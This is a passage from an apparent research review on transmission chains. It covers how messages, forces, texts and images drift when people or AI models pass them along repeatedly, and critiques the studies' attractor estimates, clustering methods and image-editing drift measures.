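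Moussaïd and colleagues explain the shift in tone by a feedback between two effects: what people hear changes how worried they are, and how worried they are changes what they pass on. For the first they use the formula

α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀),

where α₀ is the listener's worry beforehand on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is the alarming share of the message, and s is how far the listener moves towards it. Their estimate of s is 0.45. Someone at 0.6 who hears a message that is 80% alarming would move to 0.69. The second effect was weaker. More worried people did filter out more of the reassuring statements, but the correlation was only 0.25.

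The formula for the first effect leaves out a constant of −0.14 from the line fitted to the data. With the constant, the average participant, who started at 0.65, would end up at about 0.58 after hearing a message that was 80% alarming. So the experiment doesn't show that individual people became more worried. The constant may just reflect a difference between the two questionnaires, though, because the first asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead of triclosan, which almost nobody knew of. Jagiello and Hills, who asked the same question before and after, found an average rise of 0.13.

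### Whether the alarm keeps growing

Ten conversations are too few to show where such a chain ends up, and only ten of the 15 triclosan chains reached that length. Moussaïd and colleagues therefore simulated longer ones. Each simulated person hears a message, updates their view using the formula, and changes the message slightly before passing it on. The more worried speakers are, the more likely they are to add an alarming statement and drop a reassuring one, while relaxed speakers tend to do the opposite. After 50 transmissions, most messages were strongly one-sided, even when they had started neutral.

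Suppose everyone in the chain starts at 0.6, s is 0.5, and the first message has ten alarming statements and ten reassuring ones. The first listener ends up at 0.55. On average, a speaker at 0.55 adds a tenth of an alarming statement and removes a tenth of a reassuring one. This small change makes the next listener slightly more worried, and that listener then changes the message slightly more. If we ignore random variation, the message is 56% alarming after 10 steps, 67% after 20 and 83% after 30, and the last reassuring statement disappears at about step 37. By then, each listener goes from 0.6 to 0.8 during the conversation.

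This goes beyond anything the group believed at the start. A chain of samplers with a shared prior wouldn't do that. It happens because the simulated speakers don't compare the message with their own view. Anyone above 0.5 makes the message more alarming, even if it is already far more alarming than their own view. If a person at 0.6 instead adjusted each message towards 60%, the chain would settle there.

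The same rule creates two basins. With s at 0.5, a group that starts at 0.4 will on average make a message less alarming if it is below 60% alarming, and more alarming if it is above that. In a group at exactly 0.5 with a neutral message, the first few random changes decide which way it goes. Moussaïd and colleagues observed this, with some of their neutral chains ending in alarm and others in reassurance. An experimenter who ran only one such chain would probably look for a cause in the group, even though chance had decided the outcome.

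So does real alarm run away like this, or does it level off? The data from Jagiello and Hills allow a rough answer. They predicted the negative share of each message from the negative share of the message its writer had received, plus the writer's initial worry and knowledge of the topic. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, their equation is

negative share = 0.381 + 0.565 × received + 0.188 × worry − 0.362 × knowledge.

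If writers have a worry of 0.5 and a knowledge of 0.3 (values chosen for illustration), a message that starts at 50% negative goes to 65%, 73%, 78% and 81%, and levels off at 84%. Each step multiplies the message's distance from that final level by 0.565. Because this factor is below 1, a message that started at 95% negative would become milder. With better-informed writers, messages would level off lower, at about 68% if knowledge were 0.5.

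On this evidence, chains of people have an attractor well above the balanced starting point but below the maximum. I would call the first few steps escalation, in this report's sense, and the later ones stability. The equation isn't conclusive, since noise in counting the statements would also lower the 0.565, and few messages may have been extreme enough to test the upper end. But the runaway result comes from a rule the simulation assumes, and the triclosan conversations were too short to test it.

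### A gain that both sides share

The clearest escalation in people comes from an experiment in which they passed on a force rather than a message. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reports on six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's finger. A motor first pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. Each person was then told to press the other's finger with the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn.

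At that rate, the force nearly doubles each time both people have taken a turn. Over eight turns it grows from 0.25 to about 3.3 newtons, which fits the measured average rise of 3.2 newtons. The experiment therefore gives a value for the constant gain in the theory of escalation.

A second experiment makes anger an unlikely explanation for the escalation. Another 12 people, tested alone, felt a motor press on their left finger and then tried to reproduce the force. They consistently pressed too hard with their right finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the feeling of a push it causes directly and subtracts part of it, so our own pushes feel about half as strong as they are. Both people in a pair can therefore honestly believe that the other started pressing harder.

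Six pairs and eight turns are enough to show an effect this regular, but not where it stops. The experiment doesn't show that anything similar happens with words. Its structure does carry over to other loops. Each person makes the same small error in the same direction, neither can see it, and an instruction to keep things equal doesn't prevent the rise. Over a single pair of turns, the error would have looked like slightly inaccurate matching.

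### What the chains leave out

A chain removes most of what surrounds a message in ordinary life, including the audience, to isolate what people do to the message when they have to pass it on. Kalish's students didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers. The students who retold the hitchhiker legend wrote for an imagined audience. Those who pictured a police officer included 25% of the details on average, against 20% for those who pictured a friend, but this advantage had disappeared by the fourth person.

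The experiments also can't measure the effect of selection, because everyone in these chains had to pass something on and the next person had to take it. Outside the laboratory, people repeat the stories they like and ignore the rest, so an alarming rumour can spread because more people choose to repeat it, even if nobody makes it more alarming. Selection might make real escalation much stronger than anything in the chains, or weaker if people get tired of alarm.

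People in a chain also usually can't check the original. Jagiello and Hills tested what happens when they can by splitting every chain at the sixth person. In one branch, that person saw only the previous message. In the other, they also got the balanced articles that the first person had read. With the articles, distortion was 20% instead of 61%, and many more new statements appeared. The negative share didn't fall significantly, and for nuclear energy it stayed above its level at the start of the chain. Jagiello and Hills take this to mean that balanced information doesn't correct the tone. But with only seven chains per topic, a moderate improvement in tone could easily have gone undetected.

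The biggest difference between people and models is memory. Bartlett's readers had to wait before they wrote, and they presumably forgot much of what they left out. A model in a transmission chain has the whole previous text in its context while it writes the next one, so it can drop a detail even though the original wording is still available.

### What to expect from models

If forgetting causes most of the loss of detail in people, a model that only has to rephrase a text should lose much less. An instruction to shorten or retell the text should bring the loss back, and names and numbers would be the first things to check. The loss should also be uneven across steps. In the triclosan chains, it was heaviest at the first two positions, and each remaining piece of information then had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. A test that stopped after two steps would therefore overestimate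 the loss over the next ten.

The pull towards the familiar should make chains with different starting texts more alike in general type, as it did with the bars, while their details may grow further apart, as the details about triclosan did. Whether a set of chains converges can therefore depend on what the experimenter measures.

The tone should shift most when the source is ambiguous, because a mixed message leaves the most choice about what to keep. It may shift in a different direction than it does in people. Perez and colleagues found near-zero toxicity in chains of models, which suggests that a model trained to be pleasant might make the news about triclosan more reassuring at every step. Whichever way the tone shifts, researchers should report the number of evaluative statements as well as their share, since the share can rise while the message becomes milder in total. It would also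 be worth starting some chains with a message that is 95% alarming. The equation from Jagiello and Hills predicts that the next message would be about 90% alarming, while the rule in the triclosan simulations predicts that a worried group would soon reach 100%.

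## Text passed from one model instance to the next

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports an early experiment that reused stories from five studies of people. ChatGPT summarised each story in chains of three, with each summary after the first made from the one before, and there were five chains per study. Like the people in those studies, ChatGPT kept more of the social details, threats, bad news and gender stereotypes than of the other content. One story doesn't say whether a man who takes an old woman's bag is helping or robbing her, and the summaries mostly gave such ambiguous details a negative reading. But most of the change came in the first summary, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary would have been enough to show the biases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence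 about loops, though it is good evidence about how that version of ChatGPT summarised.

A retelling that keeps a story's negative details isn't necessarily gloomier than the original. For *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated the emotions in retellings by people and by ChatGPT, and the emotions stayed stable. This may differ from Acerbi and Stubbersfield's result because they counted only which of the original details survived, while the raters judged the whole retelling, including anything the retellers had added.

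### Estimating where a chain will end

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts and used one of three instructions, which told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new one, or continue it. Five runs of 50 steps for every combination of model, text and instruction produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. Software scored each text for toxicity (from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), length, and reading difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs).

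Their formula for the attractor, I/(1 − s), treats 50 steps as one big step. It assumes that another 50 steps would follow the line they had fitted to the first 50,

final = I + s × initial.

At the attractor x, the line returns the same value, so x = I + sx. Subtracting this equation from the first one gives

final − x = s × (initial − x),

so every 50 steps multiply the distance to the attractor by s. The strength, 1 − s, is the share of the distance that disappears each time.

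For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, the attractor is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and its strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 0.9 should score 0.48 after 50 steps, 0.396 after 100 and 0.379 after 150. A text that starts at 0 should score 0.3, 0.36 and 0.372 at the same steps.

The strength of the pull depended heavily on the instruction. It was strongest when the model was told to continue the text, weaker when it was told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was told to rephrase it. Further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result. This fits the Bayesian theory, in which a chain loses the influence of its starting point faster when each step passes on less information. For example, a model that continues a story and returns only the new part passes on none of the original sentences.

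Chains told to continue the text or take inspiration from it had a more positive attractor than chains told to rephrase it, although the same theory predicts that the attractor should not change with the instruction. The instruction presumably affects what the model tends to write as well as how much of the input survives, so the attractor depends on both the model and the instruction.

Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, which was close to zero. Perez and colleagues compared two of the models with their base versions, which had only gone through pretraining, and found the toxicity attractor in about the same place. Post-training, which teaches models to be polite, seemed to strengthen the attractor without moving it much. Length was less predictable. Chains of GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to make texts shorter, while chains of Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

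Perez and colleagues also report a case where comparing two models after a single step would be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic. This can happen when toxicity falls quickly to a low level with one model and slowly to an even lower level with the other. Suppose each step of model A keeps 30% of a text's toxicity and adds 0.05, while each step of model B keeps 70% and adds nothing. If toxicity starts at 0.5, it is 0.20 after one step with A and 0.35 with B. By the sixth step, it has levelled off at about 0.07 with A, but is 0.06 and still falling with B. The experiment allows 180 such comparisons (15 pairs of models, three instructions and four properties), so this one reversal doesn't show that rankings flip often.

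### What the formula can miss

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property. This is not very surprising, because there is an attractor whenever the line relating final scores to starting scores has a slope between −1 and 1. A slope of 1 or more would mean the differences between the starting texts had survived 50 rewrites in full or grown. Random noise in the scores also flattens the line, even if the real tone of the texts stays the same.

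The strength is also easy to misread, because it measures how little the starting text still matters, and chains can stop depending on their starting text without converging. Suppose that, whatever the starting text, half of the chains end at a positivity of 0.9 and half at −0.9. The fitted line is then flat at 0, and the formula gives an attractor at 0 with the maximum strength of 1, although no text ends up near 0. Something like this may have happened with the two groups of Llama 3 chains.

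The most doubtful assumption is that the second 50 steps would work like the first, even though they would start from text the model has already rewritten 50 times rather than from a person's writing. A chain that changed a lot in the first five steps and then froze could produce exactly the same fitted line, but it would not change any further. Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors again from the first ten steps alone, and judged by eye that the results matched the texts at step 50. This supports the method only within the 50 steps they observed.

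A chain can also look settled and then change again. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, preliminary paper from the same group, describes a single chain of 50 stories that changed in bursts. The stories stayed similar in meaning between steps 14 and 41, and then their meaning shifted.

### Why paraphrases come back

Wang and colleagues found that eight models tended to alternate between two wordings, as in the filibuster example. Each model paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. To calculate a periodicity score, they counted the character edits needed to turn each version into the one two steps earlier, as a share of its length, and subtracted the average from 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini.

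A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score is evidence of a cycle only if neighbouring versions differ. In a test with longer texts and a prompt that demanded varied grammar, versions two steps apart differed by 33% on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 68%. So the wording changed at each step and then largely changed back at the next.

The task itself explains much of this. After paraphrasing A as B, a model needs a different wording with the same meaning, and A is a likely choice even though it is no longer in the model's context. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Two-step cycles also appeared when models polished or clarified a text, or translated it back and forth. They persisted when four models took turns, which suggests that they depend more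 on the task than on any one model.

The cycles were also stronger because Wang and colleagues passed on the most probable of the ten candidates the model wrote at each step. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the periodicity fell. Raising the temperature also weakened the cycles, but didn't break them before the text turned into nonsense.

Tacheny's negation loop didn't return to its starting sentence, though by this reasoning it should have cycled too, since the opposite of the opposite is the original claim. The loop began with a sentence about music connecting people, and at every step the model had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "completely in an abstract way". Such a sentence has many abstract opposites, so negating one of them is unlikely to restore the original. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, similarity to the first sentence mostly stayed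 below 0.2. When the model only had to make the sentence more fluent, similarity levelled off at about 0.75.

The negating loop may not really have wandered, because Tacheny's test for stable clusters requires each text to resemble the one just before it. A loop that alternated between two opposite claims would fail this test at every step and so look as if it never settled. Comparing texts two steps apart, as Wang and colleagues did, would reveal the alternation. Even the fluent sentences formed five, two or one clusters, depending on how wide a cluster Tacheny allowed. All of these results come from one small model and one starting sentence, apparently with a single 50-step run for each instruction.

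### What happens to the facts

A chain that settles into a stable wording may have introduced errors before it settled. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus that received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion. The figure stayed at 50,000, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

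Mohamed and colleagues used another language model to judge what share of each version's statements the original supported. For news stories, that share fell roughly five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as through French. They suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. A chain through Thai that mixed Llama and Mistral did worse than Llama alone but better than Mistral alone, while through French the mixture did slightly worse than either.

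They also report that accuracy fell faster with more languages in each round. But a round through four other languages involves five translations, compared with three for a round through two. After ten rounds, the four-language chain had gone through 50 translations and scored 0.054, barely worse than the two-language chain's 0.063 after 30. The faster decline looks like an effect of the number of translations rather than the variety of languages.

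When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This is what the theory suggested for loops that copy closely. Similarly, Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature strengthened the pull of the attractor when Llama3-8B rephrased or took inspiration from a text, but not when it continued the text and had little to preserve. Stricter translation prompts also reduced the loss of accuracy. The rate at which a chain loses accuracy therefore depends partly on the temperature and prompt the experimenter chooses.

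In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and measured omissions instead of errors. They marked 26 details in a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. At every step, they instructed the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 details remained at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the article shrank to about 50 words.

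The town's name survived in every chain, and about a third of the dates did. Quotations and hedges, such as the remark that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared within a few steps. A reader of the final version could learn where the libraries were and roughly what they would cost, but probably not who doubted the plan or why.

Much of the loss probably comes from the instruction, since asking for the important parts amounts to asking for a summary 100 times. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the level of about nine details as an attractor, but all 100 chains started from the same article, so we don't know whether other articles would settle at the same level. A count of surviving details would also miss an error like the travelling 50,000, and an accuracy check would miss omissions.

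### Certainty moves to the middle, emotion falls

For certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara varied the starting text. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from one full of "might" and "possibly" to one that called weight loss a biological certainty. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all of them were close to 4.4.

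The average gap between the more hesitant five versions and the more assertive five shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. In Perez and colleagues' terms, s is about 0.08 and the strength about 0.92. Because the scores approached the same level from both sides, this is the clearest attractor in any of these text chains, although it comes from one topic and one instruction.

Emotion behaved differently. Five versions of a post about leaving a job ranged from a flat announcement to excited capitals. A language model rated their intensity from 1 to 7, with these averages:

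| Version | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every version became calmer, even the calmest. The fourth ended up below the second, so the chains didn't just compress the scale.

These figures also show how the attractor formula can fail. A straight line through the five pairs has an intercept of 0.29 and a slope of 0.46, which puts the attractor at 0.54, below the scale's minimum of 1. The formula assumes the same proportional drop in every block of 100 steps, but the chains dropped sharply in the first ten steps and then levelled off at an average just above 2.

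Whether the original emotion lasted also depended on which emotion it was. In another set of posts, it was still dominant after 100 steps in 96% of the anxious chains, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but in only 32% of the hopeful ones and 4% of the disgusted ones. Most of the disgusted chains had turned hopeful. However, the scoring model had to pick one of these five emotions, so even a text that had lost its emotion received a label. Each emotion also had only one starting post, and a different disgusted post might have kept its emotion more often.

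After 100 steps, Ghafouri and Ferrara changed the instruction for one final step, asking Gemini to share the text with a human reader instead of another AI agent. The share of anxious posts that still came across as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still came across as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The final step changed almost nothing in the news article and did not restore its missing details.

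### What readers notice

About 200 people per experiment read either an original text or the version written for human readers at the end of a chain. For the article about the libraries, the average score on four factual questions was 81% with the original and 42% with the final version. Most readers of the final version correctly answered the questions about the project's cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but almost none could give the number of new jobs (2%) or name the councilman who had voted against the project (1%). The drop came from these last two facts, which the chain had removed. Readers were about as good as before at finding the facts that remained. They also rated the final version as less informative than the original.

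Readers found the texts about sweeteners more credible after the chain. On a scale from 1 to 7, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hesitant version and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that passing text through models makes it look more authoritative while removing its substance. This conclusion combines results from different texts, since the library article lost facts and the sweetener paragraphs gained credibility. The original sweetener paragraphs were also unusually hesitant or assertive, so almost any moderate rewrite might have seemed more credible. However, readers found the emotional posts less genuine after the chain, and a text about data privacy less fair to different views.

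### Whether anything keeps rising

The text about data privacy is the clearest candidate for escalation. It originally described three viewpoints that various people hold and said that each involves trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts kept an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints, and 59% still mentioned trade-offs. Frameworks, numbered points and advice replaced the lost material. Instructional phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per 100 words. This rise continued gradually over the whole chain, whereas most of the loss of details happened early.

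That counts as escalation as defined here, at least for the first 100 steps. But the figure measures the density of instructional phrases. If this text shrank as much as the library article did, it would have ended with fewer of these phrases than it started with, even though their share of the text grew. The text did not turn into propaganda. A language model rated its advocacy for any one position at 1.04 before the chain and 1.88 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

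Persuasive arguments also survived better than weak ones, but mainly when they shared a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave Gemini texts about housing or about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text contained two strong arguments and two weak ones, classified based on earlier research with people. After 100 steps, 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% from the weak ones. When each argument went through a chain alone, the difference nearly vanished. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. This is a form of selection, even though nobody chose between outputs, because a shrinking text can't hold every argument and Gemini dropped the weak ones more often.

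In absolute terms, most qualities that could have escalated in these chains fell instead. Toxicity dropped almost to zero, emotional intensity declined, and hedges and quotations disappeared. Certainty rose only in texts that started out less than moderately certain. Length rose or fell depending on the model and the instruction. This roughly matches the theory's prediction for learners who drift towards what they usually write, and differs from the triclosan chains, where alarm grew.

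One reason may be that almost none of the instructions were to increase some quality of the text. The nearest exception is Tacheny's request to make a sentence "slightly more natural and fluent" at every step. Repeating this request could in principle push a text further in one direction each time, but the loop settled within about 20 steps, perhaps because a sentence can only become so fluent. A text might be able to keep getting more vivid or exciting for much longer.

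## Image loops: captions, copies and repeated edits

Image loops differ in how much of a picture reaches the next step. In a caption loop, one model describes the picture and another draws a new one from the description alone. In a copying loop, a model receives the whole picture with an instruction to reproduce it. In an editing loop, the model also receives the whole picture, but the instruction at each step is to make a change, such as a new hat or a cloudier sky. By the reasoning about samplers, caption loops should lose the original picture fastest, because a short description leaves out most of it.

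### Captions

To start their caption loops from varied prompts, Hintze and colleagues had Llama 3.2 write one-sentence scenes from random words, then spent 2,000 rounds replacing the sentences that most resembled the others. They ran each of the 100 resulting prompts through the loop with the describing model set to seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Milton describes a loop that began with a prompt about a prime minister trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit over newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Some of the prompt's meaning was bound to be lost, since a picture can't show that a peace deal is fragile.

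Hintze and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between captions, where 0 means the same and values near 1 mean unrelated. After 100 steps, captions were 0.85 to 0.87 away from where their run began. Pairs of starting prompts were about 0.90 apart on average, so almost nothing of the original meaning remained. Captions changed fastest early on, and after about 20 steps the size of each further change stayed level.

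Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and urban night scenes. They conclude that the runs converged on these motifs whatever they started from. The number 12 is weak evidence for this, because their clustering method sorts any set of texts into as many groups as the user requests. They chose the number with a rule of thumb, stopping where extra groups no longer improved the fit much. The same procedure would also produce a number for the starting prompts, but they describe using it only on the final captions. Some groups are also very broad, such as one that covers both landscapes and animals and another that covers domestic scenes and food.

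The method found between 14 and 20 groups within single temperatures, but only 12 in all 700 captions together. The pooled set includes every caption from each temperature, so it can't contain fewer motifs than one temperature alone. The method must have drawn coarser groups in the larger set, so 12 isn't a count of attractors. Hintze and colleagues take the lower number as a sign that different temperatures lead to the same motifs, but shared motifs would only explain why the pooled number isn't far above 20, not why it is below 14.

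The pictures are better evidence. Bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows recur among the 100 endpoints, each of which came from a different prompt. This is a judgement by eye, and a firmer test would check whether captions from different runs were more similar at the end than at the beginning.

Hintze and colleagues also tried every pairing of four image generators with four describing models, using 40 starting prompts for each. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much captions changed from step to step, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. This does not prove that the describing model steers the loop, because about 85% of the variance came from neither model nor their combination, which leaves the starting prompts and chance. The measure also covers only how far a caption moved, not which motif it moved towards. Because it compares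 captions, a describing model with more varied wording will score higher even if the pictures hardly change.

Hintze attributes the lighthouses largely to the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph. The essay *Epistemic calibration* suggests that the cause is training on people's preferences, which teaches systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney which outputs reliably please. The experiment didn't vary either kind of training. Nor did it rule out a simpler possible explanation, that the instruction to describe every picture in "vivid, artistic terms" could easily produce storms and dramatic light by itself. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) treats the setup as a test of what generative systems preserve when no one intervenes, but repeating an instruction 100 times is a kind of intervention.

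The motifs also may not be endpoints. Hintze and colleagues ran a few loops for up to 1,000 steps without analysing them systematically. The pictures became consistent after about 100 steps, but some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred steps later. If a run had a 0.3% chance of leaving its motif at each step, it would stay for 333 steps on average, and 74% of runs would not switch in a given 100 steps. In a 100-step experiment, most temporary motifs would then look like endpoints.

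The main generator, Stable Diffusion XL, was more than two years old when the paper appeared in December 2025. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had already run a caption loop with stronger models, using GPT-4o for the descriptions and DALL-E 3 for the pictures. They started from 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and ran the loop on each for 40 generations. The original subject was still present in 68% of the pictures at generation 10, 50% at generation 20 and 40% at generation 40. Fire hydrants disappeared quickly, while people, trains and apples lasted much longer. Toilets often disappeared too, but the rest of the bathroom stayed, so those pictures changed least by visual measures.

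Unlike Hintze and colleagues, they found no common endpoint. Pictures from different runs were no more alike at the last generation than at the first, and neither were the descriptions. The image measure may explain part of the disagreement. It gave two nearly identical bathrooms a similarity of 0.51 and two unrelated pictures 0.20, so it might not detect that two runs had both ended at a lighthouse. But the comparison of descriptions should have detected a shared motif. The disagreement may also stem from differences in setup, since GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens per picture, against LLaVA's 50 words, and the runs were shorter. Convergence on stock motifs therefore looks real for one family of older models under one instruction, but remains doubtful for caption loops in general.

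Conde and colleagues also report calm stretches, which they define as at least four steps in a row with above-median similarity. Runs had 1.7 of these on average. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 39 steps was above the median, a run would have about 1.2, so chance could account for much of this apparent stability.

Caption loops can also change who appears in the pictures. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports a drift towards younger people for every emotion and activity it covers, and towards female-presenting people for every emotion. In sports scenes the loop also moved towards women, against the usual stereotype. Lost information is a harder way to explain this drift, because if a caption left out age or gender, the generator could fill it in either way. The generator seems to have defaulted to younger and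 female-presenting people.

### Exact replicas

Copying loops also became famous because the people in the pictures changed. Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025) traces the trend to March 2025, when an X user asked GPT-4o 74 times for an exact replica of a photograph of a pale, curly-haired friend. The last picture showed a heavier, dark-skinned woman resting her head on her hands. A repost in April drew 9.1 million views, according to The Daily Dot. Another user repeatedly asked for the same photograph "5 seconds into the future", and the young white people in it became shorter and brown-skinned. The copies of Dwayne Johnson became abstract instead.

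Astral Codex Ten attributes the changes of race to the model's slight preference for diversity, which compounds. A colour cast could also explain them, without any preference about race. DailyAI's *Create a replica of this image* (2025) describes a warm, orange tint in some of these loops, along with eyebrows that end up looking almost painted on. A picture that lost 1% of its brightness with every copy would have 48% left after 74 copies. Once the skin had darkened enough, the model might redraw the hair and features to match, much as Bartlett's owl became a cat.

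Selective posting complicates both explanations. People share the loops that produce strange images, and nobody knows how many others just became blurry. The famous loops didn't all end with the same result, which is weak evidence against a single strong attractor.

Copying pictures with no people in them would help to separate a colour cast from a bias about race. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) ran almost this experiment with Google's Nano Banana Pro. They copied 12 pictures, including a skyscraper, a misty forest and a plate of dumplings, 100 times each in five separate runs, telling the model to make an exact replica without alterations. Noise became obvious after 5 to 10 copies, and loops also developed a green tint. So a colour cast can build up with nobody in the picture. The colour of the cast seems to depend on the model, though, and the viral loops were made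 with a different one.

The damage recurred across repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely cause. It also didn't depend on one particular instruction. The decline continued when Tang and colleagues reworded the request, changed the temperature and resolution, and asked the model to remove noise. The invisible watermark that Google adds to its pictures might have accumulated, but two open models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen Image Edit, also degraded over 20 copies. FLUX.2 scattered points over objects, while Qwen simplified textures and duplicated things from one side of the picture on the other.

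The copies also lost detail. In a grid of cartoon faces, the eyes were red, orange, purple and blue at first, but within about five copies only red and blue remained. This resembles the levelling in chains of people. The noise has no counterpart in those chains, and it is a clearer case of escalation than anything in the caption loops.

### How an edit damages what it should leave alone

An image editor that adds a hat to a portrait regenerates the whole image, including the wall behind the sitter. An encoder first compresses the portrait into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. Another network, in many current editors a diffusion transformer, then generates a new latent from random noise, guided by the old latent and the instruction. A decoder turns the new latent into pixels, and the next edit starts by encoding those pixels.

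Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, separate the two sources of error. Let z be the latent of a picture, G(z) the latent that the transformer generates when told to change nothing, and Φ(z) the latent after the editor has decoded that result and encoded it again. A perfect editor would return z. The actual error is

Φ(z) − z = [G(z) − z] + [Φ(z) − G(z)],

where the first bracket is the error from regeneration and the second is the error from compression.

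Many researchers had blamed repeated compression for most of the drift. To check, Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds of compression alone and ten of regeneration alone. Compression mostly disturbed fine texture, and its effect stayed fairly stable. Regeneration shifted colour, tone and overall structure more, and these shifts accumulated. If the viral loops worked similarly, their colour cast would have come from regeneration rather than compression. However, the experiment used open models, so this is only a guess about GPT-4o.

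Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured visible difference on a scale where 0 means identical. After ten rounds of FLUX.2 edits meant to change nothing, pictures averaged 0.46. Without the compression between rounds, they averaged 0.32, which suggests that regeneration alone does about 70% as much damage. The team then added a correction that keeps the broad colours and tones of each new latent close to a running average of earlier rounds, which lowered the difference to 0.26. In tests on two closed editors, the correction lowered the difference for Qwen Image 2.0 from 0.76 to 0.62 but left Seedream 4.0 unchanged at 0.62 on this measure.

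Ordinary editing sessions are shorter than 100 steps and contain real changes. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave image-editing models 100 sequences of eight edits each. On a scale of 0 to 10, a language model rated how well each picture preserved what the instructions hadn't asked to change. Two automatic measures together scored image quality from 0 to 5.

| Editor | Consistency, edit 1 | Edit 4 | Edit 8 | Quality, edit 1 | Edit 8 |
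|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 | 4.17 | 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 8.53 | 6.80 | 4.19 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 | 4.22 | 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 | 4.27 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.43 | 7.51 | 5.56 | 4.12 | 4.05 |

The fall in average consistency probably overstates the typical drift. Once a sequence scored below 6 for consistency or for following the instruction, Chen and colleagues counted it as failed and gave it 0 from then on. If a quarter of the sequences failed and the rest stayed at 9, the average would be 6.75. Chen and colleagues did not apply this rule to the quality scores, most of which barely changed. But they saw artefacts in skies by the eighth edit, even with closed models, so the quality measure may be too coarse to detect damage at this stage.

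As in the text chains, the ranking of models can change as the chain gets longer. Seedream 5.0 Lite preserved slightly more than Nano Banana 2 after one edit but much less after eight.

Drift can also enter an editor through its training examples. Chen and colleagues had Nano Banana 2 produce 10,000 sequences of eight edits in an ordinary loop. It produced another 10,000 by drawing four stages at once on one canvas, so that most stages weren't copies of earlier output. They separately trained the same open editor on each set. After eight edits, the editor trained on canvases scored 4.22 for quality, compared with 3.96 for the one trained on loops.

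### Anchoring each edit to the original

The obvious remedy is to stop regenerating regions that should stay the same. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, cut the object out at full resolution, edit only that piece, and blend it back in. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, let the editor redraw everything but then keep only part of the result:

new picture = W × edited picture + (1 − W) × previous picture.

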